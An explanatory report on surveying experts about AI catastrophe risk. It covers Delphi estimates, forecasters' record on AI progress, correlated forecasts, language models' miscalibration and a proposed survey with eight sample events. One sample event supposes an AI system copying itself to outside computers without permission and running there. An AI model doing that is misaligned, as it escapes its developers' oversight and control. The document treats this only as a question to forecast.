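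In the later rounds, the experts saw histograms of the panel's answers, written reasons, and summaries of those reasons. An AI system produced at least some of the summaries. Saeri and colleagues report the final estimates but give no figures for how far these moved between rounds, so it isn't clear whether the exchange changed many minds. The survey also pre-filled each expert's previous answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

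The final estimates differed a great deal between the two scenarios. The table shows the mean probability of catastrophic harm for four of the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

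Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With precautions, five were still above 10%, and all 24 were at 5% or more.

In these figures, "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or an equally serious harm to something like democracy. An expert who gave 20% may have been thinking mainly of the money. The panel may also have been more worried than AI experts in general. Of the 826 people whose invitations Saeri and colleagues could track, 20% completed the survey, and experts estimated only the risks they said they knew about. As few as 34 had expertise in a given risk, so differences between risks may partly reflect who answered.

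The mean of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities has a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. Like the AI Impacts interval, this describes uncertainty about the mean, not the range of opinion. A mean near 20% could arise if every expert said 20%, or if a quarter said 80% and the rest said zero. Saeri and colleagues say that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were.

The figures also don't give the chance of at least one catastrophe. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but the risks in this study overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not assess the joint probability and that the outcomes are probably correlated. Different experts answered about different risks, so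 an analyst can't combine each person's estimates for all 24 before pooling across experts. To get the overall chance, the organisers would have had to ask every expert for it directly.

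## How well calibrated are AI experts, and can language models stand in for them?

It is too early to say how well calibrated AI experts are. In recent forecasts, they mostly underestimated progress in AI capabilities, though by less than superforecasters did. But AI tends to advance quickly or slowly on many measures at once, so these errors are weaker evidence of poor calibration than their number suggests. Language models now do about as well as skilled people on many short-term forecasting questions, but that doesn't make them good substitutes for experts on AI risk. They are often badly overconfident when asked for ranges, and success on short-term questions is little evidence that they can forecast long-term risks.

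### What the resolved forecasts show

The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Three were about how well AI systems would score on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general academic knowledge (MMLU) and understanding long texts (QuALITY). A fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

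| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on climate technology. In 2024, machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. The median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts may simply expect faster progress in their own fields, which would explain both results.

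Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no sign that it beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

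The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel has also underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025 the median expert predicted the best AI system would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The error is smaller than it sounds, because the set had only 15 problems, according to a comment on the post. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, when the experts had expected AI to solve about two in 2026.

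In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares more of the panel's forecasts with what happened. Most panellists expected AI systems to be able to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and AI reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. However, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Todd is a member of the panel and chose which forecasts to discuss, so this is not a full scoring.

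He also mentions a large error in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey. The median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, although mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result.

In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) looked at an earlier set of 111 questions, 69 of which had clear answers. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications.

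### How much information linked forecasts carry

Todd's explanation of his errors shows why counting them separately would be a mistake. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would continue. Many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so the same assumption, that progress would land between the two, made his forecasts too low on several measures.

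For *n* forecasts with the same probability and a correlation of *r* between every pair, the number of independent forecasts that would give an equally precise estimate of the expert's success rate is

effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]

With 20 forecasts and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent forecasts is 20 / 6.7, or about three. The 6.7 is the factor by which the correlation increases the variance of the number that come true. Adding questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, so even a thousand forecasts correlated at 0.3 are worth less than four independent ones.

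Suppose an expert gives each of 20 forecasts an 80% chance and 12 come true. If the forecasts are independent, a calibrated expert would see 12 or fewer come true only about 3% of the time, so the expert is probably overconfident. If the forecasts share one unknown success rate and have a correlation of 0.3, a calibrated expert would see 12 or fewer come true about 21% of the time.

The same problem affects the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament. Suppose each figure in the table is the probability a group gave to a result at least as good as the actual one. For a calibrated group, these probabilities should average 50% in the long run. If the four outcomes were independent, a calibrated group would average as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% about one time in 1,000, and as low as the experts' 24.6% about one time in 25. If a single cause determined all four, this would happen about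 one time in ten for the superforecasters' average and one time in four for the experts'. The truth is probably somewhere in between, so the superforecasters' record is decent evidence that they expected AI to progress too slowly, while the experts' record is much weaker evidence that they did.

Asking more experts doesn't solve this, since a thousand experts answering the same questions face the same outcomes. It would help to ask about things with different causes. Five groups of four forecasts, correlated at 0.3 within each group but independent between groups, are worth about ten independent forecasts. The true correlation between AI forecasts is unknown, though Prieto's mixed results suggest it is well below 1 across different kinds of question.

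### Overconfident or too slow?

"Overconfident" may be the wrong word for forecasters who underestimated AI, because the usual formula gives different results depending on how the statements are worded. Suppose someone judges five statements, each saying that AI will pass a particular test by 2026. They give each statement a 20% chance, and AI passes all five tests. Their mean confidence is 20% and all the statements are true, so the formula makes them underconfident by 80 points. If the statements had said that AI would fail the tests, the same person would have given each an 80% chance and been overconfident by 80 points.

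An analyst can avoid this by always scoring the answer the forecaster thinks more likely, and this person then counts as overconfident. But readers could wrongly conclude that the person should be less sure of everything about AI. The person was too sure that progress would be slow, and someone who was too sure it would be fast would get the same score. Reports on AI forecasts are more informative if they also give the direction of the errors.

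### From short-term forecasts to extinction

In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, so short-term accuracy isn't evidence for either side in the debate about extinction.

There could still be a real relationship that the data are too noisy to show. A score based on 38 questions, some of them linked, depends partly on luck. If luck accounts for three-quarters of the variation in the scores, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as only 0.2.

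Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret. The algorithm that assumed nothing would change was more accurate than individual forecasters, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. It would also predict that humanity will survive, but that wouldn't be evidence that the risk is low.

A record of ordinary forecasts also can't show whether someone's small probabilities are right. Suppose an expert gives a 1% chance to each of 100 independent events, and none happens. The chance of this is 37% if the expert is right, 90% if the true risk of each event is 0.1%, and 13% if it is 2%. So even 100 outcomes would be consistent with a twentyfold range of risks, and there is no comparable set of AI catastrophes and near misses.

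Forecasters can also be well calibrated on average and still be wrong about an important subject. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms found that forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some very important areas. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and it is hard to find short-term questions whose answers indicate long-run outcomes.

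More questions from the 2022 tournament will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts will look better, but that will be only one outcome.

### Asking language models for a count

Language models are an appealing substitute for experts, whose calibration is hard to test, because a researcher can give the models thousands of questions with known answers. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested three models that are now old. They gave each model ten multiple-choice science questions at a time and asked how many it could answer correctly. In a separate prompt, they asked it to answer the questions. This measures set-level confidence, but the model estimates its score without answering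 the questions, whereas people in the quiz experiments estimated theirs after answering.

Xu and colleagues compared this with two other methods. In one, the model answered a question and rated its confidence in that answer. In the other, it answered ten questions and then estimated how many it had got right. The table shows averages for the three hardest tests, in physics, chemistry and biology. All figures are percentages.

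| Model | Confidence per question | Count after answering | Count without answering | Share actually right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 83 | 82 | 60 | 40–44 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85 | 88 | 54 | 36–38 |
| GPT-4o | 86 | 74 | 64 | 46–49 |

(The confidence figures are upper limits, calculated by adding the reported calibration error to the share of right answers.)

Only GPT-4o seems to have had a gap like the one in people, giving a lower count than its confidence in single answers implied. The other two models were about as overconfident about the set as about single answers. All three gave much lower counts when they didn't have to answer the questions first. Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer interferes with judging confidence, but their experiment doesn't establish this.

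Lower counts also aren't always better. Claude 3 got almost 90% of college biology questions right, and its calibration error was 17 points when it gave a count without answering, compared with 4 points when it rated each answer. As with people, a method that lowers confidence helps on hard questions but can worsen calibration on easy ones.

Xu and colleagues say their method cut GPT-4o's average calibration error by 58% compared with rating each answer, but they seem to have swapped the averages for GPT-4o and Claude 3. Their results for the nine individual tests give a reduction of 43% for GPT-4o and 58% for Claude 3.

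They also told the models to answer as different kinds of people. The models expressed more confidence as an "expert" and less as a "layman", although their accuracy was similar. A researcher who tells a model to act as an AI expert may therefore get more confident answers that are no more accurate.

### Language models' ranges

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on the kind of question we discussed earlier for experts. They asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for a best guess and a 95% range for each of 400 population statistics, such as the percentage of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes.

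The models' 95% ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. Larger models did better, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 42.6% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at 9.5%. People's ranges are usually too narrow as well, but even the best model fell more than 50 points short of 95%.

Hobor and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning for the nine models that could reason before answering. More reasoning widened the ranges relative to the estimates, but it didn't significantly improve the hit rate and had no consistent effect on accuracy. In a smaller test, letting models search the web made their estimates worse overall, particularly for models that were already accurate.

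The researchers could correct the ranges afterwards. They used 30% of the questions to measure how far each model's best guesses were from the truth, relative to the width of its ranges. They then chose a multiplier large enough to cover about 95% of those errors and applied it to the ranges for the remaining questions. For example, with a multiplier of 2, a range 10 points wide is replaced by one that extends 20 points either side of the best guess. The correction brought most hit rates close to 95%.

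The correction requires known answers to similar questions. These are easy to find for health statistics, but nobody has a set of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the multiplier. Correcting a model's ranges for next year's benchmark scores might be possible, though the known answers would have to come from a period when AI was progressing in much the same way.

### Language models as members of a panel

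Researchers have good reasons to want a substitute for human experts. Jackson and colleagues name the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as one obstacle to using Bayesian networks for AI risk. Experts' time is also expensive. A language model can answer hundreds of questions in an hour, and a researcher can ask each one in a new session. The researcher can then easily ask the same model for single probabilities in one session and a count in another, without the first answers influencing the second.

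Models have also become much better at forecasting. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters in July 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, the professionals had won by 20 points.

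These results are impressive, but they come mainly from short-term questions with clear answers. The July result came from ForecastBench, the institute's own test, which includes questions from prediction markets. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that no forecaster on ForecastBench, human or AI, had reliably beaten the market price it was given. Most long-term AI risks have no such price to rely on. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons. Good Judgment has a financial interest here because it sells human forecasts, but this limitation would apply to any new test.

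Conditional questions are a more specific worry, because estimates like Carlsmith's depend on them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought the systems had probably improved but were still worse than the best human forecasters.

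There is less evidence about forecasts of AI itself. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), people and GPT-4o received the same evidence about 100 AI-related advances. People got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right and GPT-4o got 52.5%, barely better than guessing. But GPT-4o is an old model, and current models would probably do better. Some of the people may also have known the outcomes, even though the researchers told them to skip any they recognised.

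Models also learn from text that includes the experts' own opinions. Kauk found that language models put existential risk from AI at about 10%, similar to the medians in surveys of AI researchers. The models may have reached that figure by processing the arguments, or they may have repeated a figure that was common in their training text. Either way, their answers are not independent support for the surveys.

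The same applies to running one model many times. If 100 runs have errors correlated at 0.9, they carry about as much information as 1.1 independent estimates. Using models from several companies would help, but probably less than it seems, because they learn from much of the same text. Adding more models can also make a forecast worse. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 AI systems lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, a much wider margin than the team of ten lost by.

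For now, language models seem more useful for preparing a survey of experts than for answering it. A researcher could use them to find ambiguous questions, or to check whether equivalent wordings get the same answer. If a survey includes models' estimates, it should report them separately, so that many copies of one opinion don't outweigh the experts' estimates.

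## How should a survey ask for confidence in a whole set of AI forecasts?

A survey should ask experts to give a probability for each forecast and to say how many of their forecasts they expect to be right. It should then show them any mismatch between the two and let them change their answers. AI Impacts, the LEAP panel and Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study all collect many estimates from each expert, but none of them seems to have asked experts how many of their own forecasts would be right. Other AI surveys may have done so, but it isn't standard practice.

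### Eight forecasts and how to judge them

The researcher has to decide what is in the set before anyone answers, because a count means little unless everyone counts the same things. In the sample set below, every event has a deadline of 31 December 2028.

| | Event | Who decides whether it happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An AI system forecasts significantly better than superforecasters on ForecastBench | Forecasting Research Institute |
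| 2 | OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue reaches $400 billion | The companies' own statements |
| 3 | US unemployment reaches 6% in any month | US Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 4 | The Clay Mathematics Institute accepts an AI system's proof of a Millennium Prize problem | The institute |
| 5 | A US federal law requires independent safety tests before the release of the most capable AI models | The text of the law |
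| 6 | A cyberattack run mainly by an AI system causes at least $1 billion of damage | A US, UK or EU government agency |
| 7 | A single failure of an AI system kills at least ten people | An official accident investigation |
| 8 | An AI system copies itself to outside computers without permission and runs there for a week | The developer or a government agency |

A real survey would need longer definitions, for example of "run mainly by an AI system", and a rule for unclear cases. The simplest rule is to count an event as not having happened if the named source hasn't confirmed it by 31 March 2029. Many questions in the Metaculus tournament lacked clear answers, and if even one of the eight questions here lacked one, a count out of eight would be hard to score.

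The events have fairly different causes, so the forecasts shouldn't all succeed or fail together. But they aren't a random sample of all possible AI forecasts, so an expert's count applies only to these eight.

Eight forecasts is a compromise, because with two, a whole-number count can only be 0%, 50% or 100% of the set, and with fifty, experts will have forgotten most of their ratings by the end. The best evidence on fatigue comes from AI Impacts, whose survey takes about 15 minutes. In 2023, 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the last page, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. This suggests that experts will finish a survey of that length, at least if someone pays them, as AI Impacts did, but it doesn't show that they think as carefully about the last question as about the first.

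A researcher who wants forecasts on forty events could ask each expert about eight of them, chosen at random. AI Impacts similarly sends most of its questions to between 5% and 50% of respondents.

### The questions

The survey has five parts, with wording along these lines:

1. **Each forecast.** "Will this event happen by the end of 2028? Answer yes or no. How likely is your answer to prove right, from 50% to 100%? Of all the answers you rate at 80%, about 80% should prove right."
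2. **The count.** "Now think about your eight yes-or-no answers together. What are the lowest and highest numbers that could realistically prove right? How many do you expect to prove right on average? You can give a decimal, such as 5.5. How sure are you that the true number will be within your range?"
3. **Links.** "Suppose the cyberattack in event 6 happens. How likely would event 7 then be? How likely would event 8 be?"
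4. **A compound outcome.** "How likely is it that at least one of events 6, 7 and 8 will happen? Include cases where more than one happens."
5. **Review.** "Your ratings imply that you expect 6.3 right answers, but you said 5. You can change any of your answers or leave them all as they are. Which did you trust more, your ratings or your count, and why?"

The survey asks for yes-or-no answers because the number of events that happen is different from the number of forecasts that prove right. An expert who gives each of eight events a 10% chance should expect 0.8 of them to happen but 7.2 "no" answers to be right. Set-level confidence means the expert's confidence in their own judgement, so the survey asks how many answers will be right. The question "How many of these events will happen?" is about AI instead.

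A drawback is that experts have to express small risks indirectly. Someone who answers "no" with 95% confidence is giving the event a 5% chance. The survey should show them the 5% figure, preferably also as "1 in 20".

The count question follows the four-step format but asks for an average instead of a best guess, because the two can differ when forecasts are linked. Respondents who are used to probabilities may just add up their ratings, which would give the researcher no new information. Putting the count question on a separate page, with the ratings out of sight, makes this less likely.

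Eight events make 28 pairs, far too many to ask about, so the question about links covers only the three harmful events, which matter most for the compound outcome. Murray and colleagues calculate compound risks from experts' estimates of the parts. If the survey also asks experts for the compound risk directly, the researcher can compare their answers with the calculation.

Experts may skip events outside their field, as Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues note in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*. The count question should therefore give the number of forecasts each expert made. Before the survey opens, a few people should try it while saying aloud what they think each question means. AI Impacts tests its questions this way. Here, it would show whether people understand "on average".

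### One respondent's answers

Suppose one expert gives the answers in this table and then revises some of them.

| | Answer | First confidence | Revised confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forecasting | Yes | 90% | 85% |
| 2. Revenue | Yes | 70% | 60% |
| 3. Unemployment | No | 80% | 80% |
| 4. Proof | Yes | 60% | 55% |
| 5. Law | No | 75% | 70% |
| 6. Cyberattack | No | 85% | 85% |
| 7. Deaths | No | 90% | 90% |
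| 8. Copying | No | 80% | 75% |
| Right answers implied by the ratings | | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| Expert's own count | | 5 | 6 |
| Chance of at least one harmful event (6, 7 or 8) | | 25% | 35% |

At first, the expert's mean confidence in the forecasts is 79%, but the expert estimates that five will be correct, which is 63% of the set. This 16-point gap is about the same as in the quiz experiments. The expert also gives a range of three to seven correct forecasts, with 80% confidence. If the forecasts were independent, the individual ratings would imply an 86% chance that the number falls in that range, so the range fits the ratings quite well even though the estimate of five doesn't.

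The expert thinks that the cyberattack would raise the chance of event 7 from 10% to 30% and the chance of event 8 from 20% to 50%. These answers put limits on the compound outcome. The chance of event 6 is 15%, so

P(6 and 8) = 15% × 50% = 7.5%

P(6 or 8) = 15% + 20% − 7.5% = 27.5%

The chance of at least one of the three harmful events can't be lower than this. It is highest if events 7 and 8 never happen together without event 6, in which case it is

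15% + (10% − 15% × 30%) + (20% − 7.5%) = 33%

The expert's direct answer of 25% is too low. The three separate probabilities alone are consistent with anything from 20% to 45%, so the researcher would not have found this inconsistency without asking how the forecasts are linked.

After seeing the figures, the expert lowers five of the ratings slightly and raises the count to six. One of the changes lowers confidence that event 8 won't happen from 80% to 75%. The chance that it will happen is now 25%, which moves the limits for the compound outcome to 32.5% and 38%, so the survey software has to recalculate the limits after every change. The expert settles on 35% for the compound outcome.

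Becoming less confident made this expert's estimate of the risk go up, because the expert had predicted that the harmful events would not happen.

The researcher should keep both the original and the revised answers, because the revised answers alone can't show whether revising helped. If five of the eight prove right, the first count was exact and the revision made it worse. If seven do, the revision helped. One expert's results would prove little.

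### Which question should come first?

Half of the experts, chosen at random, should give their ratings before the count. The other half should answer yes or no to each event, give the count, and then rate their answers. The researcher can then compare the first group's ratings with the second group's counts, because each group gave those before answering the other question.

Everyone still answers both questions, so the researcher can also measure the gap between each person's ratings and their count. Separate groups for the two questions would make this impossible. If everyone answered in the same order, the researcher couldn't tell whether the ratings had influenced the count. The ratings could have this effect, since students in Griffin and Buehler's study were more cautious about a set of projects when they had also judged single ones.

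The groups don't have to be very large. The standard deviation of the counts in Fleisig and Zakay's quiz was about 20 points, or 1.6 forecasts out of eight. If AI experts vary as much, the difference between the average counts of two groups of 100 has a standard error of

√(1.6² / 100 + 1.6² / 100) = 0.23

so a difference of one forecast would be unmistakable and a difference of half a forecast would be just detectable.

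Survey researchers have studied a similar problem, in which a survey asks about a whole and one of its parts, in either order. Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1991), in *Assimilation and contrast effects in part-whole question sequences*, asked people how satisfied they were with their relationship and with their life as a whole. The correlation between the answers was 0.67 when the relationship question came first and 0.32 when it came second. They argued that asking about the relationship first brought it to mind, so people gave it more weight when judging their whole lives.

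*Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with 7,460 people and did not reproduce this result. It found correlations of 0.38 when the relationship question came first and 0.44 when it came second, a small difference in the opposite direction. The original study had asked these two questions before any others. Among the 470 people in the replication who also answered the pair before any other questions, the correlation was 0.41 in both orders.

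Order can still matter for other questions. *Contrast effects and subtraction in part-whole questions* describes a telephone survey of 913 adults in Oregon and 786 in Idaho. People answered a question about their state's economy differently when a similar question about their local economy came first. "Subtraction" in the title means leaving out of the whole what one has already said about the part.

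Neither study tested anything like a count that follows eight ratings, so they don't show which order is better for an AI survey. But subtraction could easily affect the compound question. An expert who has just estimated the risks of a cyberattack, a fatal accident and an AI system copying itself might take "How likely is an AI disaster?" to mean some other disaster. The sample wording therefore names the three events and specifies that the estimate should include cases where more than one happens.

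### Does consistency make answers more accurate?

An analyst can make an expert's answers consistent without going back to the expert. Predd and colleagues use a method that replaces the answers with the set that obeys the laws of probability and has the smallest sum of squared changes. In one of their examples, a judge called Chris gives one event a 95% chance, another 0%, and both together 60%. The closest consistent answers are 95%, 30% and 30%. But Chris may have mistyped the 0%, or misread "both" as "either". Asking Chris might reveal the mistake, whereas the analyst's correction only averages the 0% and the 60%.

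For simple rules about sums, replacing the original answers with the closest consistent ones never increases the total squared error, because what actually happens is always consistent.

If an analyst reconciles an expert's ratings and count automatically, the result depends on the units of the count. The expert in the example gave ratings that implied 6.3 right answers, but a count of 5. If the analyst treats the count as a number of forecasts, the closest consistent answers lower every rating by 14 points and raise the count to only 5.1. If the analyst treats it as a share of the set, they lower every rating by about 2 points and raise the count to 6.2. The guarantee applies to both corrections because it concerns the total error in all nine answers, so the analyst can't use it to decide whether to trust the ratings or the count.

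Analysts can also weight each person's forecasts by how consistent they are. Karvetski and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, asked 58 students about 60 topics. For example, the students estimated the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. Only one man can have been first, so the third probability should equal the sum of the other two.

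Suppose a student answers 70%, 20% and 60%. The closest consistent answers are 60%, 10% and 70%, and the distance from the original answers is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.17. One of the formulas that researchers have used to turn this distance into a weight is

weight = *e*^(−*β* × distance)

where the analyst chooses *β*. With *β* = 10, this student gets a weight of 0.18, while a perfectly consistent student gets 1.

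Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the students' answers in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*. Weighting by consistency reduced the average error by up to 21.4% compared with equal weights, and by up to 38.0% in another task, where people had to work out probabilities from statistics. These are the best results from many combinations of formula and group size, so analysts who chose a formula in advance would probably do less well. Wang and colleagues (2011) studied real forecasts in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, using nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election. They improved accuracy by giving more weight to the people who seemed more credible.

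Weighting students' answers by consistency worked better when related statements appeared far apart in the survey. Collins and colleagues explain that someone who knows Armstrong was first on the moon will be consistent without trying, even after dozens of other questions. When related statements appear together, people who don't know the answer can also make their numbers add up. Consistency is therefore a better sign of knowledge when people aren't trying to be consistent. It will be a much weaker sign once an AI survey has shown experts their inconsistencies, so anyone who wants to weight experts by consistency has to use the answers they gave before that.

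Giving more weight to experts with a small gap between their ratings and count would be a mistake, because people can be consistent without being accurate. Someone who rates all eight answers at 50% and expects four to be right has no gap, and neither does someone who rates them all at 100% and expects eight. In Collins and colleagues' statistical task, four people answered 50% to everything, which was consistent but wrong by about 25 points on average, and some of the formulas gave them a lot of weight. Among the students, consistency on other topics was also a poor guide to accuracy on a new one.

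In these studies, analysts corrected or weighted the answers, and respondents did not get to reconsider their answers after seeing where they conflicted, so we can't assume that the review step improves accuracy. Many experts will probably change their count to match the total from their ratings, since that means editing one number instead of eight. This would make their answers consistent without adding information.

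A survey could test the review step by showing half of the experts their inconsistencies and asking the other half only to look over their answers again. The feedback helped if only the group that saw its inconsistencies becomes more accurate. If both groups improve equally, a second look was enough. The researcher would have to repeat the test with several sets of events, because all the experts in one survey face the same eight outcomes. Until someone has done this, the revised answers are best described as what experts think after a reminder, not as corrections.

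### What to publish

The survey report should include the exact wording of every question, the order in which each group saw the questions, and the rules for judging the events. It should list the ratings and the counts separately, before and after the review, and include how many experts changed their ratings and how many changed their counts. A summary could read: "Experts were on average 79% confident in each answer but expected only five of their eight answers to be right. After seeing the difference, they expected six."

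Some experts will have a large gap between their ratings and their count, and others will have none or one in the opposite direction, so the report should give the range that contains the middle half of experts, as well as the average, for each answer and for the gap. Analysts should calculate each expert's gap before taking a median. Suppose three experts' ratings imply five, six and seven right answers, and their counts are five, six and three. The medians are six and five, which suggests a typical gap of one forecast, but two of the three experts have no gap.

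A report should label any answers it has converted. Converting "no, 80%" to a 20% chance that the event will happen is exact, and an analyst has to do it before pooling answers from experts who chose different sides. But an expert's estimate that five of eight forecasts will prove right does not mean that the expert gives each one a 63% chance. Reporting it that way would mislead readers, much as the Forecasting Research Institute did when it confused a panel share with a probability. Publishing each expert's anonymised answers would let readers check the calculations and try other ways of combining the answers.
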